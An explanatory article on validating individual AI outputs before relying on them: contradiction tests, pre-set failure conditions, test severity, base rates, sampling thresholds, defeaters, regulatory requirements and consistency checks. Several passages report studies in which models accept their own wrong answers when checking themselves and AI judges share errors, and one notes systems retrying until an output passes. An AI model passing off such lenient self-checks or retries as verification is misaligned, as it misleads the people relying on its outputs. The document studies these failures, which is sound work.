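# Contradiction tests and failure conditions for validating AI outputs before they are relied on

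## What does it mean to validate an AI output before relying on it?

Validating an AI output means checking a particular answer, program, proof, forecast or report from an AI system before anyone acts on it. Many of these outputs now come from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate a reply piece by piece. A lawyer might validate an output by looking up every case an LLM has cited, and a programmer by running generated code on awkward inputs before installing it. Both could be stricter by first writing down which observation would make them reject the output, then looking for it.

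Validating an output is different from evaluating the system that produced it. Developers usually evaluate a system with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and report the share that the system got right. That score describes average performance on those tasks, but a lawyer checking a citation needs to know whether that particular citation is correct.

### One answer and the average

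*The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, reports that one model scored 0.927 across all workflows but 0.319 on reconciliation, which involves comparing a statement with the records and finding any discrepancy. Three other models scored between 0.917 and 0.986 on reconciliation. Someone who knew only the first model's overall score would expect its discrepancy figure to be right more than nine times in ten. The 0.319 is also an average over different kinds of questions. The model did about as well as chance at judging whether a statement reconciled, and gave the correct amount far less often.

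An average accuracy for a narrower set of tasks is more useful, but it still can't show whether a particular answer is correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) gave one unmodified model the same 40 problems twice, 27 in mathematics and 13 in programming, with some randomness in its choice of words. Both runs were right or both were wrong on only 31 problems. On the other nine, one run was right and the other was wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found milder variation in an experiment on AI for public services, where unchanged repeated runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. It also found that leaving out the disputed questions raised the reported accuracy without changing any labels.

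The gap between benchmark performance and reliability in use widens when a system generates many candidate answers, ranks them and returns the top one. *The geometry of AI validation* (2026) points out that the reliability of such a system depends on whether the answer it selects is true, so highly ranked errors matter much more in use than in a benchmark average. In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds more generally that a method's good performance over many applications is necessary but not sufficient for a specific claim to count as well tested.

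### The terms

"Contradiction test" is not a settled term, and people do this work under several names. Consistency checking compares answers with one another. Metamorphic testing, which comes from software engineering, checks whether outputs change as they should when someone changes the input in a known way. Falsification comes from philosophy of science and statistics. Verification covers anything from a machine-checked proof to one AI model reviewing another's work.

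Suppose an LLM summarises a clinical trial by saying that 412 patients took part and that the drug halved the relapse rate. The summary is the *output*. It contains at least two *claims*, single statements that can be true or false, and it implies others, such as that the trial had a comparison group. Before anyone examines the output, the user sets a *failure condition*, an observable result that will lead them to reject it. In this case, the condition might be that the trial's registry entry gives a different number of patients. Comparing the two numbers is a *contradiction test*, which checks what an output implies against something it must not contradict.

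Tests go wrong in two ways. If the drug actually cut relapses by a tenth, the summary is wrong but still passes the registry check, which covers only the patient count, and this is called a *false acceptance*. If the registry entry gives the planned enrolment of 450 but 412 people took part, a correct summary fails the check, which is a *false rejection*.

Software testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct an *oracle*. Many tasks lack one because the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. This is the *oracle problem*. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why it is especially bad for LLMs. A question may have many acceptable answers, the same prompt may produce different ones, and users often state what they want only loosely ("helpful",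 "faithful to the evidence"). Contradiction tests avoid part of the problem because seeing that two answers cannot both be right takes less knowledge than knowing the right one. However, they check only a necessary condition for correctness. An output that violates the condition has a fault somewhere, but one that meets it may still be wrong.

### When one sentence contradicts another

One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences *contradict* each other if they cannot both be true. Otherwise they are *neutral*. "The bridge opened in 1932" entails "the bridge opened before 1940", contradicts "the bridge opened in 1934", and is neutral towards "the bridge carries trains". The contradiction between the two dates shows that at least one is false, but not which one, and both would be false if the bridge opened in 1936.

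Everyday sentences are rarely this clear-cut. In one dataset for natural language inference, the task of labelling sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction, 100 people labelled every pair. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that their disagreement ranged from none to 1.58 bits, about what an even three-way split would give. People therefore don't agree on whether some pairs contradict, and a failure condition that depends on such a pair will not settle much. In Kohli's main experiment, nine LLMs labelled 1,000 pairs. On the 51 pairs that all nine got wrong, about half of the mistakes were contradictions that the human majority did not see, although only 16.5% of all pairs were labelled as contradictions. A test that leaves the comparison to an LLM may therefore reject some outputs that agree with the evidence.

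### What an output can contradict

| The output may contradict | Example of a failure condition | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | The total in the text differs from the sum of the report's own table | A report that takes every figure from the same misread column |
| Its sources | The cited judgment does not contain the quoted passage | A faithful summary of a mistaken source |
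| The result of running it | The sorting program returns an unsorted list on any of 500 inputs | A program that fails only on an input nobody tried |
| A measurement | The scale differs from the stated weight by more than 100 grams | An error too small for the scale to register |
| A later event | The river passes three metres by Friday, against the forecast | A badly wrong probability, since one event is compatible with almost any |

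Checks for self-contradiction take little time and compute. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks on a model's intermediate steps that take about 22 to 25 milliseconds each and don't require another LLM. The paper also acknowledges that local checks cannot establish whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises.

Running a program provides evidence from outside the model, provided the model did not also write the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* deletes the model's own checks from the generated code, then runs hidden tests in an isolated process with a time limit. Without that step, the code would be tested only against the model's own expectations, which is a check of self-consistency. Later events are the hardest standard for a model to have influenced, but they usually come after the decision. People can use them to judge how far to trust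 the next forecast.

### Refutation and severity

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsification central to his account of what distinguishes science from other disciplines, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He built on a logical asymmetry. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. The claim "This function sorts every list correctly" has the same form, so one incorrectly sorted list refutes it even if the function has sorted a thousand others correctly.

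Universal claims are easier to refute than to confirm, but AI outputs also contain other kinds of claim. "Invoice 118 was for £4,310" is about one thing, and checking the invoice can confirm it as easily as refute it. "There is a precedent for this argument" is harder to refute than to confirm, because one genuine case is enough to confirm it, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule one out. Anyone writing a failure condition needs to know which kind of claim it is for.

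According to Mayo, how much support a claim gains from passing a test depends on the test's *severity*, the probability that the claim would have failed the test if it were false. Her book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) sets two requirements: the data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement.

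A research report can meet her first requirement but fail the second. Suppose an AI-written report claims that violent video games make children aggressive. The failure condition is that hours of play and playground aggression show no correlation. The data show a correlation, so the claim passes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example and notes that the same correlation would appear if aggressive children sought out violent games, or if bullying caused both, so the claim would very probably have passed even if it were false.

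Mayo's cautionary example is a model from Duke University that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. Over 100 patients signed up for trials that relied on it. The developers appeared to have checked the model on held-back data, but according to a student whistleblower they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. When two researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

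Severity also distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well it has been tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, even necessary, long before they regarded it as well tested around 2012. Similarly, there may be good grounds to expect a fluent answer from a model with a strong record to be right, even though nobody has checked it.

When tests are statistical, Popper's asymmetry can reverse in practice, because whether a pass or a fail is more informative depends on which error the designer has kept rare. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not predict, such as an applicant's gender. She designs the test so that an algorithm with this flaw will rarely pass, which makes a pass evidence that the flaw is absent. A fail is inconclusive, because a sound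 algorithm may also fail. On admissions data, her algorithm passed for gender but not for race, and the second result alone does not show that the algorithm is flawed.

### When the test is at fault

Rejecting an output because it failed a test assumes that the test worked. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist's prediction always follows from a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of physics, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false but not which one. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a draft encyclopedia entry, makes the general claim that hypotheses can only be tested empirically in groups. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine objection, partly after the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended Duhem's idea well beyond physics.

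An AI output can fail a check because the check itself is wrong. *Logical AI OS* (2026) used an automatic checker to decide whether LLM answers had followed instructions, then had two AI auditors review a sample of its verdicts. On instructions about structure, such as how many items a list should have, the checker had returned 94 verdicts of "violated". By the first auditor's count, 49 of those were checker errors, such as failing to recognise numbered lists as lists, 15 came from a misreading of the instruction, and only 30 were right. The auditors found no such errors in a sample of 60 "kept" verdicts. The auditors were also AI systems, and they agreed with each other on 87.4% of the 214 verdicts they both judged, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, anyone who relied on the "violated" verdicts would have rejected many correct answers.

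The philosopher Larry Laudan thought the general doctrine was either true but innocuous or dramatic and false, according to the introduction to Duhem's chapter. The innocuous reading seems right for testing AI outputs. Not every rejection seems arguable, because people can check the test itself. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI-built financial spreadsheets, checked the AI judge that grades them. For each of 109 grading criteria, the judge graded two spreadsheets three times each, one that met the criterion and one into which the task's author had put an unambiguous violation. It wrongly failed 1 of 327 clean cases and missed 11 of 327 violations. When this judge fails a spreadsheet, it is therefore much harder to blame the judge, at least for violations like the planted ones, though mistakes that an AI system makes by itself may be less clear-cut.

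### How much a pass is worth

Those two error rates, with one more number, give the probability that an accepted output is correct. Let *p* be the probability that an output is correct before the test, *t* the rate at which correct outputs pass, and *f* the rate at which wrong outputs pass. Correct outputs that pass make up a share *pt* of all outputs, and wrong ones that pass make up (1 − *p*)*f*. So:

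**P(correct, given that it passed) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)**

If *p* = 0.7, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, then out of 1,000 outputs, 665 of the 700 correct ones pass and so do 30 of the 300 wrong ones. A user who accepts whatever passes is right 665 times out of 695, or 96%. If *f* is 0.6 instead, the same 665 correct outputs pass along with 180 wrong ones, and the figure drops to 79%, a small gain on the 70% the user had before testing.

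Passing a test multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *t*/*f*, where *t* is the share of correct outputs that pass and *f* is the share of incorrect outputs that pass. If *t* is 0.95, the multiplier is 9.5 when *f* is 0.1 and about 1.6 when *f* is 0.6. If *t* and *f* are equal, the multiplier is one and a pass provides no evidence that the output is correct. A user therefore can't judge how much a pass means from a high *t* without also knowing *f*, which people measure less often because it requires a supply of outputs known to be wrong.

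Measured values of *f* vary widely. The spreadsheet judge's was 3.4%, but in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models checked their own answers to questions about medical images and accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones. With *p* and *t* as before, a pass from such a checker would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 70% to about 76%.

The prior, *p*, matters as much, and a benchmark average can be a misleading estimate of it. The model from *The Checking Problem* has an overall score of 0.927. If the user takes that as *p* and applies a test with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, a pass seems to imply a 99% chance that the output is correct. On reconciliation tasks, where the model scores 0.319, the same pass implies an 82% chance. Treating *p* and *f* as independent is also risky when a person does the checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that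 human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so *f* may rise as the AI system improves and its errors become rarer.

Mayo and Morey (2017) object to judging tests this way. In *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, they argue that base rates and quantities computed from them are irrelevant to evaluating a statistical test and draw attention away from the evidence. They have a point about scientific hypotheses, where it is hard to say which population of hypotheses should supply *p*. But someone deciding whether to act on an output is closer to the patient in *Biomedical nerdview*, a post about medical screening. An epidemiologist cares what share of the sick and of the healthy a test identifies correctly, while a patient with a positive result wants to know the odds that she has the condition, which depend on the base rate. The formula still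 accounts for severity, since 1 − *f* is the test's average severity over the wrong outputs it is given, though its severity for a particular kind of error may be far lower.

All of this assumes that the output is tested only once. If a system keeps trying until something passes, more wrong outputs get through than you would expect from *f*.

### When a second test adds nothing

Running a second test may lower *f*. With *f* = 0.6, 180 of the 300 wrong outputs passed the first test. If the second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it passes 60% of those 180, or 108, along with about 632 of the correct outputs. About 85% of the outputs that pass both tests are then correct.

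If the second test instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 180 wrong outputs and all 665 correct ones, so the share of accepted outputs that are correct stays at 79%. The user learns nothing from the second test. Its benefit depends on how often it passes wrong outputs that the first test has already passed, and when the two tests share their errors, that rate is 100%. If the second test accepts the same wrong outputs but also rejects some correct ones that the first accepted, the share drops to 78%.

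AI checkers share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A more accurate model is a better checker on its own, but it may give a less useful second opinion on another accurate model.

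Kohli used this sort of correlation to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). His nine LLMs, from seven model families, had *r* = 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was worth 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

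Dependence is strongest when a model checks itself. Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the origin hidden. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for each model's general leniency. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem afresh did not remove the bias. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it.

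Varying the checker helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that had produced the material found 42.7% of them, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so greater ability may explain part of the gain. The study also has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) varied the language instead of the model. It had LLMs translate programming tasks into formal requirements, and compared pairs of translations in one formal language with pairs in two different ones. Using two languages reduced the rate at which both translations were wrong in the same way from 10.07% to 5.72% on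 one set of tasks, but only from 25.23% to 21.88% on another.

A more direct remedy is to have the second test check something the first did not. Jin and colleagues took an answer the model had accepted and a rival answer, and asked what visible detail in the image would tell them apart. A fresh copy of the model then reported on that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the report into a verdict. This overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

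## How is a failure condition written before the output is seen?

A usable failure condition has five parts: the claim under test, the observation that would count against it, the threshold for rejection, the person or program that checks, and what happens if the output fails. People often settle the claim but leave the rest until they have seen the output, when they may already want it to pass.

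Suppose an AI system has sorted 20,000 customer complaints into categories such as billing, delivery and product safety, and a company plans to use the totals to decide which problem to fix first. A manager writes, "We won't use the labels if they turn out to be unreliable." Two colleagues could look at the same labels and disagree about whether they are unreliable. The table compares her wording with a version they could apply without asking what she meant.

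| Part | Too vague to apply | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The labels are reliable | Fewer than 5% of the 20,000 labels depart from the company's written category guide |
| Observation | Mistakes turn up | A complaint has a different label from the one the guide gives it |
| Threshold | Too many of them | One or more among 40 complaints picked at random |
| Checker | Someone on the team | A complaints handler who cannot see the AI system's labels |
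| What follows | We think again | Nobody uses the totals until the developers have relabelled all 20,000 and a handler has checked 40 new ones |

A failure condition has to name something that would probably be observed if the claim were false. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, a study of research proposals written by AI models, warn against convenient aggregate measures on which every outcome looks like progress. "Complaints fall after we act on the labels" would be one, because complaints could fall for many reasons even if a tenth of the labels were wrong. They also point out that a condition can give a direction instead of a number, as long as it is clear what to measure, what to compare it with and which result would contradict the claim. For some outputs there is nothing to count. A summary of a lease fails if it leaves out a break clause in the lease, and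 mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify, against a short list of fixed criteria.

It matters who checks the output, because a handler who sees "delivery" beside a complaint may talk herself into agreeing. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, part of the Australian government's rules for testing AI, requires agencies to give testers and developers a degree of independence from each other.

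If the output fails, the company can reject it, repair it, abstain or escalate. Rejection suits the complaint labels, because a handler who finds four errors in 40 knows roughly how many labels are wrong overall but not which ones. Correcting those four could leave nearly 2,000 others. Repair works when the check locates the fault, such as a wrong page citation in a report, but the repaired output has to pass the check again. Abstaining means withholding all or part of the output, so the company might use the billing and delivery totals but not the product safety total. Escalation is for results that the condition doesn't settle, such as a complaint on which two experienced handlers disagree, and the condition should name the person who decides.

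### Forty complaints out of 20,000

The handler picks 40 complaints at random, labels them herself and compares her labels with the AI system's. If any differ, the company rejects all 20,000. When the true error rate is *e*, the probability that all 40 labels are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself 40 times, so:

**P(reject) = 1 − (1 − e)^40**

At an error rate of 10%, the company rejects the batch with probability 98.5%, and at 5%, with probability 87%. At 1%, which most companies would probably be happy with, it still rejects the batch 33% of the time. The size of the batch makes almost no difference, so forty complaints picked at random from two million would give practically the same figures.

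If a sample of 40 complaints contains no errors, the handler can rule out only error rates above about 7.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 7.2% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 40 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. An error rate just below 7.2%, which the sample can't rule out, would mean more than 1,400 wrong labels.

The rule also treats all errors alike. Suppose 200 of the complaints report an injury, and the AI system files them all under "delivery" but labels every other complaint correctly. The error rate is only 1%, so the company would accept the batch two times out of three, with every injury missing from its product safety total. If some errors matter far more than others, the company should not test only the overall error rate. The manager could add a second condition, under which the handler also checks 40 complaints that contain words such as "burn"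 or "hospital". She would have to select these by wording because the labels are what she is testing.

### What the two errors cost

Whether a 33% chance of rejecting a good batch is too high depends on the cost of that mistake and the cost of accepting a bad batch. Suppose one batch in five has a 10% error rate and the rest have 1%. Relabelling a good batch unnecessarily costs £5,000, and each check costs £3. The table compares three rules when accepting a bad batch costs £50,000 and when it costs £200,000. The averages include only the costs of mistakes and checking.

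| Rule | Rejects a batch with 10% errors | Rejects a batch with 1% errors | Average cost if a bad batch costs £50,000 | Average cost if a bad batch costs £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 40, allow no errors | 98.5% | 33.1% | £1,592 | £2,035 |
| Check 40, allow one | 92.0% | 6.1% | £1,168 | £3,582 |
| Check 100, allow three | 99.2% | 1.8% | £452 | £687 |

With 40 checks, the company has to choose between accepting more bad batches and rejecting more good ones. Allowing one error is cheaper if accepting a bad batch costs £50,000, and much more expensive if it costs £200,000. The two rules cost the same at about £82,000, which is 16 times the cost of rejecting a good batch. If half of all batches were bad instead of a fifth, the strict rule would be cheaper once accepting a bad batch cost just over four times as much as rejecting a good one.

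Checking 100 complaints reduces both errors and saves several times the extra £180 it costs. The result would be different if each check took a lawyer an hour. The prices here are invented, and real ones are often guesses, but even a rough ratio between the two costs is a better basis for a threshold than a round number that sounds strict.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose the company allows no errors, and the handler finds one. She looks again and decides that the complaint was ambiguous, so the AI system's label was reasonable. She may well be right. But if she would have excused any single error this way, the company was in effect allowing one error, and its chance of accepting a batch with a 10% error rate was 8.0% rather than 1.5%. If she would have excused up to three errors, the chance was 42%.

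The severity of a test depends on what the checker would have excused, as well as on what she found. If a handler finds no errors but would have excused three, her test was much weaker than the written rule describes, and nobody can tell this from the result. A condition fixed in advance limits what she can excuse, provided it also covers the awkward cases. For example, the manager might decide that an ambiguous complaint counts as an error unless a second handler, also without seeing the AI system's label, independently gives it the same one.

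Wang and colleagues cite as their model the Registered Report, in which researchers commit to which results would confirm or disconfirm their hypothesis before they collect any data.

A threshold fixed in advance can still be a bad one. The automatic checker in *Logical AI OS* was wrong about most of the structural violations it reported, and registering its rules beforehand would not have made it more accurate. People should be able to change a condition when they learn that it rejects good outputs. The safest way is to record the change and apply it to the next batch, because anyone who applies it to the current batch already knows how it will affect the result.

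### Asking a model what would refute its own proposal

An AI model can write the failure condition itself. Wang and colleagues tested how well four models do this for research proposals. They assembled 200 groups of four machine-learning papers, with an unresolved tension between the papers in each group. In one group, for example, one paper attributed a drop in invented facts to a method that retrieves passages before reasoning about them, while another paper's results suggested that simply retrieving more would be enough. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote one proposal per group.

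Every proposal had six required fields: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the measurement that would decide it, the result that would support it and the result that would refute it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the proposals in pairs with their authorship hidden. It judged each of the 1,200 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers excluded 250 pairs from the ranking because the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie. In the ranking based on the other 950, GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. This order was the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the pairs.

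The models differed little in how well they stated a refuting result. When the judge scored a subset of proposals on separate qualities, it found a difference in falsifiability in only 33 of 180 judgments, and falsifiability alone decided just one comparison. The models differed much more in the feasibility of their proposals and their choice of measurement. In one pair with nearly the same hypothesis, both proposals were falsifiable, but the winner's test was more severe because its measurement isolated the mechanism in question. The losing proposal relied on an overall score that many mechanisms could have improved.

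The judge could detect a bad refuting result. When the researchers put an obvious defect into the refuting result, the judge preferred the original proposal in all 40 comparisons. With subtler defects, it preferred the original in about 54% of comparisons, whereas it always called a tie when the change was a harmless rewording. The models' falsifiability scores were therefore probably close because most of their conditions were adequate, at least by this judge's standards.

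Wang and colleagues compared proposals that included a refuting result with otherwise identical ones that did not, and the judge showed no systematic preference for either. They conclude that including a refuting result makes a proposal easier to audit but not better. That seems right, although they don't give the number of comparisons. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, the experiment also can't show whether a model proposes a different idea when it is told in advance that it must state what would refute it.

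The human evidence is thinner. Three computer science undergraduates judged 90 of the pairs and often disagreed. In the 39 cases where a majority picked a winner and the judge's verdict was stable, the majority agreed with the judge 34 times. More importantly, nobody ran any of the proposed experiments. The study therefore shows that current models can write a plausible failure condition on request, but not how often such a condition would expose a false hypothesis.

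### A condition for what an algorithm predicts

Some claims need a statistical test designed to detect one particular way they could be wrong. Coston's test for admissions algorithms, for example, checks whether an algorithm predicts gender or race at least as well as it predicts success in law school. Success is hard to observe, so she used first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam as stand-ins.

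Coston first used held-back data to convert the algorithm's scores into separate probabilities for each outcome. Then, for each student, she measured how far each probability was from the truth and ranked the four outcomes from best predicted to worst. If the algorithm predicted race and the three permitted outcomes equally well, race would be equally likely to take any rank. She therefore shuffled the outcomes within each student's record many times and counted how often race's average rank was as poor as the real one. The algorithm passes only if the shuffled rank is almost never that poor.

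The first algorithm passed on gender because gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, and it failed on race because race was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second algorithm, which Coston had trained to hide race, also failed on race.

The race result may have a simpler explanation, which is that 93% of the students in Coston's data are white. Someone who knew nothing about a student could put the probability of being white at 93% every time, and the logarithmic penalty Coston uses would be only 0.07 for each white student. For above-median first-year grades, the same person would have to put the probability at 50%, and the penalty would be 0.69 for every student. Race could therefore rank first for most students even if the scores contained no information about it. Coston holds that converting the scores separately for each outcome removes the effect of such differences,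 but it's hard to see how it could remove this one. The first algorithm's scores do contain information about race, since a randomly chosen white student outscores a randomly chosen non-white one 89% of the time. But the ranking could result from either that information or the high share of white students, which is another reason to treat a fail on this test as inconclusive.

In her second example, Coston kept to her threshold when a result narrowly missed it. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Coston tested whether it predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts whether the defendant is under 25, and better than it predicts whether the defendant is Black. She allowed a 5% chance of wrongly passing either comparison. With two comparisons, the smaller *p*-value, the probability of so favourable a result if the algorithm had the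 flaw, could be no higher than 0.025. The value for race was 0.025504, and she recorded the result as inconclusive. A researcher who was free to pick the threshold afterwards could have used the customary 0.05 and reported a pass.

If an algorithm fails, Coston says the first step is to collect more data, because the sample may have been too small to show a real difference. If it still fails, its developers should reconsider what they are trying to predict and whether their data can stand in for it. She warns against repeatedly changing the model until a version passes. Developers who expect to try a repaired version should list it as a candidate before the first test, so that the threshold can allow for the extra attempt.

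### Defeaters

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A *defeater* is a reason the argument could fail, written into the case. The term comes from the philosophy of knowledge, where John Pollock distinguished two kinds, evidence that a conclusion is false and evidence that the reasons given for it don't support it. Safety engineers often add a third kind, a reason to doubt the evidence itself.

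The company argues that a handler found no errors in 40 random complaints, so few labels are wrong, and the complaint totals are therefore good enough to act on. The safety team might object that it knows of 30 injury reports filed under "delivery", which is evidence against the conclusion. Someone might point out that the handler could see the AI system's labels after all, which casts doubt on her result. Or all 40 complaints might have come from the first week, before the company launched a new product, so her result could be accurate but still be weak evidence about the other 20,000.

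Unlike a failure condition, a defeater can concern the test rather than the output. Defeaters therefore help with Duhem's problem, that an output may fail a check because the check is faulty, and with the opposite problem, that a faulty check may let a wrong output pass. Some defeaters can themselves become failure conditions. For example, the company could decide beforehand to discard the handler's result if the log shows that she opened the AI system's labels, or if any month is missing from the sample.

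For each defeater, the people making the case have to find evidence that answers it, change the argument, or state that they accept the remaining doubt. If they can do none of these, they should not rely on the output for that purpose. A list with every defeater answered can still omit an important one, so it helps if the people who write the list want the case to fail.

### What regulators require

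Most official requirements apply to AI systems and not to individual outputs. The EU's AI Act comes closest to explicitly requiring a failure condition. Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit scoring, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. They must do so before the system goes on the market or into service. The paragraph gives no numbers, so a developer could comply with a threshold that is set in advance but too lenient. The requirement is not yet binding, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

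The Australian criteria require agencies to define how they will decide whether a test case has passed, by comparing the actual output with an expected one. Because a single run may not be enough when a system's answers vary, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests repeating the case and setting thresholds and minimum values. It also lists designing test cases from the requirements before anyone builds the model as one way to reduce bias in testing. Where no full specification exists, agencies can compare the system with the manual process or older software that it replaces. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* also requires agencies to try incorrect and harmful inputs, introduce faults deliberately and simulate rare cases. The tests examine individual outputs in order to judge the system.

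In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes a framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA asks a company to define the question and the model's role in answering it, assess the risk, write a test plan, carry it out, report any departures from it, and decide whether the model is adequate. Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A model that alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect is high risk. A model that checks the fill level of every vial is medium risk if staff also measure a sample from each batch, because the decision doesn't rest on the model alone. Higher-risk models need stricter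 acceptance criteria, but companies have to propose the figures.

The FDA describes five possible responses when a model falls short. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more training data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the intended use. A model that fails in one role may therefore be acceptable in a smaller one. That is sensible, but it also lets a company narrow its claim until the evidence supports it. The main protection against this is the duty to report departures from the plan.

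The framework dates from January 2025 and still appears to be a draft. Even a final version would contain only recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles for AI in drug development, which also favour a risk-based approach and a clearly defined use. The principles are high-level and voluntary, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

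The FDA has taken a much firmer line on single outputs in drug manufacturing. On 2 April 2026 it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a manufacturer in Michigan. The company had told inspectors that it used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The agency wrote that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The acting head of the FDA's drug centre later said the same about drug manufacturers in general, adding that the review must come before anyone acts on the output.

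This establishes who checks the output and what follows if nobody has cleared it. The FDA has not said how much review is enough, as the National Law Review points out, or whether a tool with a strong record needs less. A quality manager reviewing an AI-written production record still has to decide which claims to check, what would count as evidence against them and how many errors are too many.

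## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

People can test an AI system's outputs for contradictions even when nobody knows the right answers. A complaints handler can check the system's label because she can work out the right one herself, but nobody can do that for the probability that a candidate will win next year's election, or for a chess position that a program evaluates better than any human player.

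*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method. A tester finds inputs with a relation *P* between them that a person can check, and works out a relation *Q* that must hold between the true answers whenever *P* holds between the inputs. If the model's outputs violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving must be at least as high as its chance of winning. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving, it has made an error, but the test can't show whether one forecast is wrong or both are.

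This kind of failure condition therefore applies to a set of outputs. If the two forecasts fail the test, a user who has no other evidence should not rely on either. The relation must also hold without exception, or the test will reject correct outputs. Fluri and colleagues mostly used such relations and accepted that they would find fewer errors as a result.

### Chess positions, sports records and bail

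A clear example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so its ratings of the two boards should match. Across 200,000 random positions of this type, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Researchers also played the move Leela recommended, which should leave its rating roughly unchanged. In one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after the recommended move.

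Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that kept altering positions to make the disagreement larger found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. So when a system is usually right, a random check that finds no failures may have had little chance of finding any.

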